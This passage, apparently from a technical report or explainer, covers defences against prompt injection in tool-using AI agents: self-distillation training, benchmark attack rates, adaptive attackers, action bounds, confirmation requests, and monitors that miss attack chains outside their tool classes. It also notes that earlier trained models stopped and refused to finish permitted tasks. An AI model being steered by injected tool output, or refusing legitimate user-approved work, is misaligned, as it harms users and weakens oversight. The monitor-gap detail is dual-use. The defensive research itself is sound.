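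*RAISED* trains a model to act on contaminated data as the original model does on clean data, without an external check. The training is meant to produce the invariance that the study of networked devices assumed. If that invariance held for every text, it would be better than a bound on actions, because the user would also get the task done.

The method is called self-distillation because a frozen copy of the model is the teacher. The copy first writes small tasks with working tools and solves them. It then writes injections for the tools' outputs without seeing the user's request. For each token $i$ of a solution, let $q_i$ be the teacher's probabilities for that token given the clean text. The student, with weights $\theta$, receives the history $h_i'$, which is either clean or contaminated, and training minimises

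$$\mathbb{E} \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i')\big)$$

The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the teacher gives the right tool call a probability of 0.9 and the injection lowers the student's to 0.3. With only two options, the divergence is about 0.79. It falls to zero when the student returns to 0.9 and rises to 0.14 if the student overshoots to 0.99. The loss penalises any departure from the original behaviour, including excessive caution.

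Earlier training methods made some models too cautious. When a tool's output told them to enter a confirmation code, these models stopped and asked the user to do it, even though the user had told them to finish the task. *RAISED* includes many tasks in which the model must follow a legitimate instruction of this kind. The table gives rates in per cent before and after training on AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn.

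| Model | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn | Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDojo | Tasks completed without an attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 39.5 → 1.0 | 53.4 → 1.6 | 84.5 → 83.5 | 61.7 → 60.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 11.7 → 0.5 | 17.6 → 1.9 | 48.5 → 50.2 | 25.0 → 25.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.8 → 0.9 | 4.2 → 0.1 | 88.7 → 87.3 | 66.7 → 68.3 |

SecAlign++, the training method behind Meta-SecAlign, reached a similar attack success rate with Gemma on AgentDyn, but the trained model completed only 45.6% of tasks when it was not under attack. The advantage of *RAISED* is smaller for a model that already resists injections. With Qwen, spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, also cut attack success on AgentDojo to 0.9%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than with *RAISED*.

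Injections still affect the trained model. In 88 pairs of clean and contaminated contexts from AgentDojo, training reduced the injection's largest effect on Gemma's internal state by about half, from 0.45 to 0.23 on a relative scale.

All of these attacks were static. The researchers also tried the adaptive attacker that Yin and colleagues built, but for most combinations of model and defence it never succeeded during training and so had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't treat this as evidence of robustness, because a weak search could also explain the failures.

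### What each claim depends on

The results differ in which texts they cover and in what could make them false.

| Claim | Texts covered | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| The selected security measures are on the approved list | All | Nobody has tampered with the program or the list |
| The set of overloaded lines never grows | All | The verifier is intact and the simulator matches the network |
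| The selected security measures stay the same | Those that leave the best-scoring combination unchanged | The attacker does not find any other text |
| Attacks on Gemma succeed 1.0% of the time on AgentDojo | The benchmark's injections | Future attacks resemble them |
| The monitor flags 70.1% of successful attacks | The recorded injections | Future attacks resemble them |

One proof assumes that the simulator is accurate, which a defender can investigate by comparing its predictions with meter readings, without knowing anything about the attacker. The proof that the selection stays the same instead assumes something about the attacker's text. Nobody can confirm that assumption before seeing the text, so in practice this proof gives much less protection.

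A measured injection success rate is still useful when the loss per action has a proven bound. Suppose every successful injection makes the office assistant take its worst permitted action, which causes a loss of 3. If training cuts the success rate from 40% to 1%, the average loss per attack falls from 1.2 to 0.03. If an adaptive attacker later pushes the rate to 100%, the loss rises to 3 per action, which is the bound.

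### The price of a short list

A tight bound gives the user less flexibility. Suppose the office assistant's owner wants to add a sixth action, forwarding documents, which saves 0.5 per task but causes a loss of 40 if an attacker misuses it. The worst-case loss for a single action would rise from 3 to 40. Judged by average loss, the action is worth adding only if attackers misuse it in fewer than 1 in 80 tasks.

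If one task in ten contains an injection and 1% of injections succeed, misuse occurs in 1 task in 1,000 and the owner has a net gain. If adaptive attacks succeed half the time, misuse occurs in 1 task in 20, and the owner loses an average of 2 per task in exchange for a gain of 0.5. The decision depends on the attack success rate, and tests can only give a lower bound on that rate.

A check that is too strict can also prevent legitimate work. In 21 test runs, Zhou and colleagues' agent never repaired the power network when the verifier accepted only actions that removed every overload at once, because each repair needed several steps. The agent succeeded in all 21 runs with the full rule and in one with no check. The full rule still forbids any plan that makes a line much worse before making it better. That restriction did no harm in 689 harder scenarios, all of which had a safe sequence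 of repairs, but other systems may not always have one.

Asking the user to approve risky actions is more flexible. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents must get confirmation before they change anything. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the change. Even when asked, a user who reads only the agent's description of an action is relying on text that an injection may have influenced. The request should therefore show the recipient and document, taken directly from the pending tool call.

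Even a correct check protects only against the actions its rules cover. Four monitors, one with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC chains. All four let the other 136 pass, which ended in actions outside the five tool classes, such as changes to spam rules or calendars. The agreement makes an error in the monitoring software unlikely, but all four monitors used the same log, in which a keyword search had sorted tools into classes. The search exactly matched the researchers' hand labels for 87% of the 54 tools they labelled.
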